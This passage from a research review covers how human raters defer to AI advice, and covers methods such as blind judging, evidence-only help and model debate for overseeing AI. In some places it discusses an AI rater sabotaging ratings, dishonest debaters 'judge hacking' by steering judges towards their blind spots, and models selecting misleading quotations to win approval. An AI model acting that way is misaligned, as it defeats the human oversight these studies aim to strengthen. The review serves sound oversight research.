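All 106 people in the main study recorded a view before they saw GPT-4's answer, and their confidence in its wrong answers still rose. The procedure resembles sequential unmasking, except that participants had only read the question when they recorded their view, whereas a fingerprint examiner who marks seven features on a print has examined the evidence. The participants mostly had a hunch. They were told to leave the slider at 50% if they had no idea, and people in the study were only slightly better than chance without help. Because everyone recorded a first view, the study could not show whether doing so made any difference.

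A proper test of the forensic procedure would have some participants do their research before seeing the model's answer, but no group in the study did this. The closest was a group of ten people who did the research and never saw GPT-4's answer. They averaged 73%, the same as people who had its help, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and with only ten people, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 82%.

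Even if the averages are equal, the mistakes could differ. Someone who copies GPT-4 repeats all 12 of its mistakes, while someone who works alone probably gets some of those questions right and makes mistakes elsewhere. Ratings from the person working alone would be more useful for training. Ten people are too few to tell whether the mistakes differed in this way.

Hiding the answer may also fail if a rater can guess it. Recchia and colleagues call this an "implicit consultancy" effect. For example, a rater checking whether a powerful model describes its own goals truthfully already knows what the answer will be, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is so capable at other things.

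### Experiments that changed the order

Researchers in medicine and criminal justice have tested whether people should make their own judgment before or after they see an AI's advice. The participants diagnosed patients or assessed defendants, so the results are indirect evidence about people who rate AI models.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to decide which of 33 possible findings each of 40 dog X-rays showed. Eleven saw the AI's opinion along with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the AI's opinion and could change their minds. The two rows on accuracy cover only the findings on which radiologists were most likely to agree.

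| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The best evidence that the AI swayed radiologists comes from borderline cases. The software flagged a finding with a red triangle if its confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it, although the X-rays in the two groups should have been almost equally ambiguous. Radiologists who made their own diagnosis before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%.

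Diagnosing first seems to have protected people mainly because they then ignored the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 decisions, and only about 5% of those the AI disagreed with. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they would have made fewer errors if they had followed its advice more often. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds an image, so diagnosing first took no extra time.

In the table, seeing the AI's answer immediately lowers accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and raises it by two when the AI is right. By those figures, it lowers overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. With 19 radiologists, neither difference is precise enough to rely on. A hospital would care most about overall accuracy, but a developer looking for a model's mistakes would care more about the four-point drop when the AI is wrong.

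Studies of the general public have mostly had similar results. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people in Spain to judge whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system that gave wrong assessments. Participants were less accurate when they saw the system's assessment before making their own. The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, a program that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials reportedly overrule RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time.

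Agudo and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. In 2019, Green and Chen found that people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made a forecast before seeing an algorithm's. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues asked people which ingredient of a meal contained the most carbohydrate. Those who answered before seeing any advice were less likely to follow wrong advice, though they still followed some of it. However, Fogliato found no effect of order in a 2021 study of predictions about rearrest.

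A newer trial with doctors comes closest to testing the effect of doing research before seeing the AI's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other worked alone first and, according to the preprint, could consult medical references and Google before seeing the AI's analysis.

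Doctors who worked alone first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw it first scored 85%. The three-point gap between the final scores could be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The group that saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points. The AI scored 87% by itself, so we would expect doctors who relied on it to do well. These averages combine cases where the AI's advice was good with cases where it was bad, so they don't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

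The trial also found that the doctors' answers influenced the AI's. Doctors in the second group pasted their own answers into the system before it gave an analysis that was meant to be independent. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A developer who wants an independent second opinion from a model would have to hide the rater's judgment from it too.

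### Keeping the two judgments apart

Because people who judge first may then ignore good advice, another option is never to show it to them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested this in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), using over 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets that covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In their method, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

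In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The researchers calculated these results by combining decisions people had already made, so nobody has yet shown that the method works as well in practice. The method needed a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17 points less accurate than people with no AI. The method gives the AI a vote, and people working separately tend to make the same mistakes as the AI. The tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. By contrast, people who received advice that contradicted their first judgment rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong, but accepted it only 34% of the time when it was right.

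These figures seem to conflict with Recchia's results, in which participants readily moved towards GPT-4's answers. The most likely explanation is that people defend a judgment when they had evidence to base it on. A dermatologist can see the mole, while a freelancer who doesn't know Lojban has only the model's explanation. If so, making raters commit to an answer first would protect them from the model's influence only when they can examine the evidence themselves, and it would also make them more likely to keep their own wrong answers.

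The most relevant comparison for rating a model is between people who see AI advice and people who don't. The pooled estimates from Berger and colleagues imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when the AI was wrong. People gained overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

### Expert raters and better models

Recchia and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to other settings, because they tested simple forms of help rather than a full debate, every question had only two answers, and the raters were not experts. They think the bias may be weaker where answers are easier to evaluate, for instance because the raters know the subject.

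Medical studies suggest that expertise helps, but they disagree about how much. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the system. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

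A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a larger difference between inexperienced and very experienced readers. When the AI reported aneurysms that were not there, the share of readings rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the experts.

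The model in Recchia's main study was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models would answer more of the study's questions correctly. This would raise the scores of raters who defer to the model without making them better at finding errors. If a model is right 95% of the time, a rater who always agrees with it will also be right 95% of the time, but will miss every mistake. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to make the questions harder as models improve, and to compare any new method with simply showing people the model's preferred answer. They also suggest showing judges that answer before an experiment begins, to see whether a stronger method, such as debate, still works on people who already believe the model.

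## Raters who are given a model's suggestions

In several of the experiments on AI advice, the model alone was at least as accurate as the people it helped, so a developer needs a reason to keep paying for human ratings. One reason is complementarity, the idea that people and AI systems make different mistakes, so combining them can be more accurate than using either alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue for it in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They argue that AI raters have blind spots, and that an answer that exploits one may not fool a person. Human values also change, and an AI cannot work out what people want in a new situation without consulting them. Finally, a capable AI rater might one day sabotage the ratings, so people need a way to check it.

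These arguments assume that raters make their own judgments. A rater who repeats an AI's verdict also repeats its errors, including any deliberate sabotage. The practical problem is how to help raters with difficult work while keeping their judgments independent. Raters tend to agree with a single suggested answer, so researchers have tried giving them several answers, or only parts of one.

### Candidate answers and subtasks

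In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Many of the tasks resemble overseeing AI. For example, raters decided whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each question under each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the committee's verdict.

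In one condition, raters had no help. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers, each with a short argument. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had earlier noticed, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, that raters fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second even when the second was right. Shi and colleagues therefore shuffled the answers and hid how confident the model was in each. In the last condition, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about and left the others to the rater. It then combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

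The table compares committees with and without help. "Wrong" and "right" refer to the answer that the same model gave when it worked alone.

| Form of help | Overall accuracy, without and with help | Accuracy when the model was wrong, without and with help | Change when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5%, 61.7% | 36.7%, 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5%, 64.5% | 36.2%, 21.8% | +11.5 points |

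Sonnet alone answered 65.3% of the questions correctly, so it got about 347 of every 1,000 wrong. Committees that didn't see Sonnet's suggestions answered about 127 of those 347 correctly, while committees that did answered only about 71 correctly, or 56 fewer. On the other 653 questions, committees that saw the suggestions gave about 48 more right answers. The net loss of eight right answers per 1,000 accounts for the full drop in committee accuracy from 62.5% to 61.7%.

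### Why overall accuracy hides the loss

If p is the model's accuracy, q₁ the raters' accuracy when the model is right and q₀ their accuracy when it is wrong, then:

overall accuracy = p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₀

Help that makes raters agree with the model raises the committee's accuracy when the model is right (q₁) and lowers it when the model is wrong (q₀). These changes can cancel out, but the drop in q₀ matters more. A perfect referee, who picks the right answer whenever either the model or the committee has it, would have an accuracy of p + (1 − p) × q₀, where p is the model's accuracy. This doesn't depend on q₁, because the model already supplies those answers. The referee would score 78.0% with unassisted committees and about 72% with committees that saw Sonnet's suggestions.

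A developer who trains on the ratings has the same reason to monitor q₀, because approving a wrong answer rewards the mistake. The raters' agreement also looks like independent confirmation even though the model's suggestions partly caused it, much as in the criminalist's paradox.

If a better model were right 95% of the time and its suggestions changed raters' accuracy by the same amounts as Sonnet's did, overall accuracy would rise by about six points. The suggestions would look helpful even though raters would catch 44% fewer of the model's errors.

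Nobody has yet found a reliable way to tell which of a model's answers need a person's correction. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer, mostly based on how confident each was, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and form of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, these rules averaged 0.3 points below using only the better source. A good rule could have helped, because people's errors overlapped less with either model's (a correlation of about 0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60).

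### How raters came to share the model's mistakes

Offering alternatives rarely helped raters notice when the model's top answer was wrong, although that was the purpose. When Sonnet's top choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% on the task about preferred replies. They couldn't see which candidate was Sonnet's top choice, so the accompanying arguments probably revealed it or persuaded them.

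In one deception question, a chatbot had told a user that people of the user's demographic were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed the user was male. When asked directly about the user's gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information. All three unassisted raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's main argument was that the reply was truthful, with the correct reading given only as an alternative, and two of the three raters who saw its suggestions chose the wrong answer. On another question, about insider trading, all three assisted raters accepted Sonnet's mistake but reported less confidence than the unassisted raters, so they seem to have deferred to it despite having doubts.

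The subtasks failed differently. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing its work. Some subtasks only restated Gemini's opinion. For a question about which of two replies a user preferred, one subtask was to choose the better reply overall, and Gemini had already entered the wrong one. Xu and colleagues had encountered a related problem when the model broke a suspicious conversation into questions about what was discussed, such as gardening, and included none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

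A model's help could also mislead raters when the model's own answer was right. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from clues about birth years, but its subtasks led three raters to three different wrong directors.

Accuracy also fell on safety judgments. On detailed household plans that a robot should have refused, committees were right 89.7% of the time without help, 84.9% with subtasks and 81.2% with candidate answers. They therefore approved nearly twice as many dangerous plans with candidate answers as without help.

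Studies of people who check AI-generated labels suggest that the effort required to correct an error and the rater's attitude to AI also affect how many errors are missed. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI-generated entries in tables of emissions data. They missed more errors when they had to supply a correction for each entry they marked as wrong, and people who liked AI missed more than people who didn't. But *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that people labelling videos left only 24.2% of the AI's suggested segments unchanged. They deleted none, however, so they may still have been working within the structure the AI proposed.

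### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They ran the three conditions as separate studies on a recruitment website in July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. Raters in one condition may therefore have been more careful or better informed than those in another. Such differences would not easily explain the results, because a weaker group should do worse on all kinds of question. Raters with either form of help did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. The same pattern appears in individual raters' answers. Averaged across the datasets, accuracy when the model was wrong fell by 12.6 points with candidate answers and 10.8 with subtasks.

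Mistakes in the answer key are a more serious concern. The researchers accepted datasets in which at least 90% of the labels were correct, so as many as 100 questions in 1,000 could be mislabelled. If Sonnet was right on many of those, then many of its 347 apparent errors were correct answers, and raters were right to follow it. Shi and colleagues themselves found a case in which raters had seemed to defer wrongly to a model that called an AI agent's behaviour suspicious, but the record showed the agent doing what the model described. The true loss may therefore be smaller than 56 corrections in 1,000.

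The models also had web search on two of the datasets when they worked alone but not when they helped raters, so the suggestions raters saw could differ from the answers used to sort the questions.

The study by Xu and colleagues found no drop in raters' accuracy when the model was wrong. It gave raters two candidate answers from GPT-5-mini on 122 test questions where that model was unsure. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% when the model was right and from 19.3% to 24.6% when it was wrong, though the second rise could be due to chance. One plausible reason for the difference between the studies is that unassisted raters got so few of these hard questions right that their accuracy had little room to fall. In both studies, the help was much more useful when the model was right. Rishub Jain helped lead both studies and the earlier one at Google DeepMind, so a replication by another group would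 be worth having.

### Evidence without a verdict

The experiments by Jain and colleagues are more informative about which parts of a model's help cause deference. Raters judged whether single sentences from a Google chatbot's answers were accurate, and they could search the web. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences by searching, selecting quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. Over 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority verdict for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, better than either alone.

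The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table gives the results for the 280 hard sentences. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from raters without help.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
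| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| All of these and the confidence score | Better | Worse |

Raters deferred to the AI when they saw its verdict with supporting information. With its reasoning and quotations added, they were 86% accurate when the AI was right, but their odds of a correct judgment roughly halved when it was wrong. They also deferred when shown a confidence score, even though the system's confidence was low on all these sentences. The verdict alone also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but that drop could have been due to chance.

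Quotations without reasoning or a verdict were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. Jain and colleagues suggest that a fact-checker can find good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. This fact-checker had learned from examples written by people, but one trained to win raters' approval might learn to select misleading quotations, a possibility the experiment could not test.

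Warnings and bonuses did little to stop raters from deferring to the AI. Raters saw warnings in several places in the interface that the AI could be wrong. In a further experiment, they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their judgments right, but they were still less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong when they saw its reasoning and verdict.

The benefit of quotations also faded with practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool scored 74.1% on the hard sentences without help. Quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing everything, including the confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The study's best result, 91.3%, came from having people with quotations judge the hard sentences and the AI judge the rest. Some of those people had already taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may account for some of the improvement over 89.3%.

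### How much evidence a rater requires

A model's suggestions can also change how much evidence a rater needs before saying yes. Accuracy does not reveal this, so researchers use signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart (sensitivity, written d′) from the amount of evidence they require (the criterion, c). If H is the share of true cases that a person accepts and F the share of false cases, then:

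d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher c means a stricter rater. Suppose half of a set of answers are correct, and two raters each have a d′ of 1. The strict rater, with c = 0.3, accepts 58% of the correct answers and 21% of the wrong ones. The lenient rater, with c = −0.3, accepts 79% of the correct answers and 42% of the wrong ones. Both are right 68% of the time, but the lenient rater accepts twice as many wrong answers.

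In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for such a shift in 290 people solving word puzzles. Participants saw 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present among them. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, to see recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, or to use a tool that let them explore the evidence but made no recommendation. Some of those who saw recommendations also got explanations or the exploration tool.

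The groups differed significantly in their criterion, but not in overall accuracy or sensitivity. People working alone were strict, with a c of about 1.16. A bare recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The exploration tool without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be chance. People spent 48.5 seconds on each puzzle with the tool, compared with 28.9 with a bare recommendation. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion was no stricter. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection, although they tested members of the public rather than professionals.

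The lower criterion may not mean that people relaxed their standards. Participants working alone seldom marked a theme as present. If the AI did so more often, people who sometimes copied its answers would also seem more lenient. In either case, an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change. The shift can also go the other way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which concerns AI models that check other models' work, argues that longer records of how the work was done make the checker more likely to reject it, even when the work is correct.

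Requiring less evidence after a recommendation can be reasonable, because advice from a source that is usually right is itself evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a rule for how strict a checker should be. The checker should mark a statement as wrong when the evidence is more than β times as likely if the statement is wrong than if it is true, where:

β = (chance it is true / chance it is wrong) × (stakes of changing a true statement / stakes of missing an error)

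If a model is right 75% of the time, and missing an error is as bad as objecting to a correct statement, the threshold for objecting, β, is 3. The checker should then leave a statement alone unless the evidence against it is fairly strong. If missing an error is six times as bad, β falls to 0.5, and the checker should object even when the evidence slightly favours the statement. On this account, checkers over-rely on a model when their threshold for objecting is too high for the stakes. A level of trust that suits someone using a chatbot to plan a meal could be far too high for someone whose approval trains the next model.

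Shi and colleagues propose testing two remedies: showing raters evidence without a verdict, and collecting their judgment before they see any advice. Some text-labeling projects already use the second. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators recorded their own labels before seeing the model's, so that the model's labels wouldn't anchor them. The model's labels were still useful afterward, because they revealed some examples the annotators had overlooked.

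## Debates between models, judged by people and by other models

Shi and colleagues gave raters an argument for each of several answers, but a single model wrote all the arguments, and raters seldom picked the right answer when that model preferred a wrong one. In a debate, a second model argues the other side. A model arguing alone can leave out an inconvenient fact or skip a weak step, and a judge who doesn't know the subject may not notice, but an opponent gains by pointing out the omission.

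Hearing a second argument is not enough by itself. Suppose that a model can make a convincing case for a right answer with probability a and for a wrong answer with probability b. In consultancy, where a coin toss decides which of two answers the model argues for, a judge who accepts every convincing case and rejects all others will be right with probability:

½ + (a − b) / 2

In a debate, the judge hears a case for each answer and picks the convincing one, or guesses if both or neither are convincing. If the two cases succeed or fail independently, the formula is the same. When true cases convince the judge 90% of the time (a = 0.9) and false cases 70% (b = 0.7), the judge is right 60% of the time either way. Debate helps only if the opponent's attacks weaken false cases more than true ones. If they lower b to 0.4 and a only to 0.8, the judge is right 70% of the time, but if they lower both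 by the same amount, accuracy stays at 60%.

### The first experiments

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that the success of debate depends on how people reason, and proposed testing it with human debaters until models could argue well enough. In an early test, Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that short debates between people did not help judges answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023. In their study, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read the text and the judge could not, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

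In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with models. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo with access to a science fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges could not see the story. Debate made both human judges and weaker model judges more accurate, and the humans were more accurate than the models under every protocol.

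In these successful experiments, the debaters could quote evidence that the judge could not otherwise see, whereas a rater checking a program or an essay can usually see all of it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage of debate shrank in earlier studies when judges could read the text themselves. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from giving judges evidence rather than from exposing bad arguments.

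### Judges who start out wrong

In Carro and colleagues' study, the debaters' only advantage was that they knew more than the judges; they had no hidden text. The researchers recruited 507 people online and used 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose the statement that seemed true and gave a confidence score. Participants in the main debate group then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and the two wrote simultaneously so that neither gained from speaking last. In the consultancy group, participants could question a single copy that argued for an assigned statement.

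About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed. A judge who holds such a belief may favour whichever debater agrees with it.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had earlier studied the same problem with claims about COVID-19, where beliefs are stronger. They screened 650 people to find 34 judges who held mainstream views about the disease and 34 who were sceptical of those views. Copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, citing scientific sources, and the judges could question them. The table shows how often judges were right before and after.

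| Study and protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The 16-point gain in the study by Carro and colleagues is statistically significant, but it slightly overstates the benefit of debate. The judges started below 50%, so random guessing would also have raised their accuracy. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, 53 of whom ended up right, and guessing would produce a score at least that high about one time in eleven. The evidence is stronger when two other groups in the study are included, both of which also read a debate before discussing it. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, the three groups together had about 324 members, and their accuracy rose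 from 48% to 59%, a result that guessing would almost never produce.

The comparison with consultancy is less certain, because the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% come from groups small enough that chance could explain the gap. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions. Judges who read a debate on one question were right 58.4% of the time on another question about the same topic, but that score was not significantly better than guessing.

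Rahman and colleagues provide better evidence against consultancy, with 448 sessions under each protocol, although only 68 people took part. Consultants who argued for the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who started out wrong, but consultants who argued for the wrong answer persuaded 51% of the judges who started out right. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debates.

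Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both belief groups. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63.4% to about 56% but raised that of sceptics from 59.3% to 64.3%, so debate's remaining advantage over consultancy among sceptics could be due to chance. Nobody has explained why hearing a single advocate helped sceptics but harmed mainstream judges.

Consultancy also made judges overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured judges' confidence with the Brier score, a squared-error penalty that equals 0.25 for a judge who always reports 50%. Judges averaged 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy, so those who heard only one advocate would have done better by always reporting 50%.

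Every judge in both this study and the main study by Recchia and colleagues recorded a first answer before reading any argument, so neither study can show whether this step protected the judges.

### Separate votes and group discussion

Developers could also ask several people to judge each debate, but discussion among judges did not improve accuracy in a study by Carro and colleagues. Groups of two to four people read a debate, answered separately and then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Adding two AI models to the discussion did not help significantly either.

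The researchers then combined the answers people had given before any discussion into simulated group votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy that human judges reached under any protocol in the study.

Most of that rise of nearly 20 points came from the debate's effect on the voters. Individuals in the same pool were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so voting itself added perhaps two to five points. The percentages also appear to come from only 72 groups, so the difference between weighted and ordinary voting is two group decisions.

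A modest benefit is what theory predicts. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

p²(3 − 2p)

For p = 0.61 this gives 66%, and seven such judges would reach 73%. But when judges are usually wrong, voting amplifies their errors. For p = 0.4, three judges would be right only 35% of the time. Carro and colleagues' figures show both effects, with groups doing worse than individuals before the debate and better after it. A developer should therefore find out whether judges are usually right on a type of question before pooling their votes.

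Independent voting has the same purpose and limit as blind verification in a forensic laboratory. It stops judges from copying each other, but they can still make the same mistake separately because they all read the same debate and may share misconceptions. The comparison with fingerprint verifiers is an inference, but in both cases adding more people doesn't cancel out the errors they share. The human results suggest that discussion took time and added nothing, with little sign that it did harm.

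### Mistakes that a debater can steer towards

Average accuracy may be the wrong measure for a judge whose verdicts train a model. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to establish to argue that a debate-trained system is safe. They assume, among other things, that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough across the questions people judge. Geoffrey Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, writes that both this safety case sketch and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

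The danger is greatest in recursive debate, where the debaters break a complex problem into simpler subproblems (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*). The judge may only have to settle one small question, but the debaters influence which question that is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument contains 100 small claims and that a judge consistently gets 2% of such claims wrong. The chance that the judge will get at least one of the 100 wrong is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. A dishonest debater who knows which claim that is can try to make the outcome depend on it, so a judge who is right about 98% of claims might still be wrong in most of the debates that matter.

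Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this judge hacking in their 2026 paper *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, the three researchers argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Adding jurors who share the same blind spot would only repeat the mistake. Carro and colleagues' human results don't test this defence properly, because their debaters argued for fixed statements and couldn't search for a judge's weaknesses.

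### Model judges and the mistakes they share

If people are unreliable judges, a developer might prefer a model, which doesn't get tired and costs far less. Some results support this. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, model judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate after a debate, compared with 70.1% for real people. Carro and colleagues' model judges were also more accurate than their human judges after debate, but the models could already answer most of the questions correctly before it. The table shows how debate affected these models when the researchers had not told them to hold any particular belief.

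| Model judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the large drop for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information a judge lacks, which would explain why people gained more than models that already had the facts. It would not explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma got worse. The arguments seem to have made false cases more convincing to those two judges.

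The researchers also instructed model judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate often pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had. When it held the false one, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% in the same situation. These judges were told both to adopt a perspective and to revise it for good reasons, so the first instruction may partly explain their resistance to changing their beliefs.

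### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues suggest why some model judges benefit from debate and others don't. They paired a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer and defended it. In debate, another copy of the stronger model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. They compared debate with open consultancy, which had no critic.

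Judges are scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns of the table cover only correct verdicts and show how often judges checked the answer themselves instead of summarising what others had said.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
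|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | None | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | None | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. Developers need this kind of improvement most. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions, so the exact sizes of these gains are not very reliable.

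Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats its objections as claims to check. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs, and neither held in the other two. Five pairs can't show which condition matters more, or whether either would be enough. Still, the second condition also came up in the human studies, where people who had a model's explanation often stopped looking for themselves.

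Two further results are consistent with the formula at the start of this section. On the programming problems, using two consultants still did worse than debate for the larger Qwen pair, because the second consultant added advocacy but no independent check. Almost all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. Later rebuttals changed very few verdicts, so a developer who only needs a label could ask for one answer, one critique and one judgment.

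### Juries of models

Panels of model judges have mostly disappointed. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Seven copies did no better than three. Discussion did improve accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3%, in panels of seven judges drawn from five models and given invented personal backgrounds. This supports using diverse panels, although the experiment can't separate the effect of different models from that of different backgrounds.

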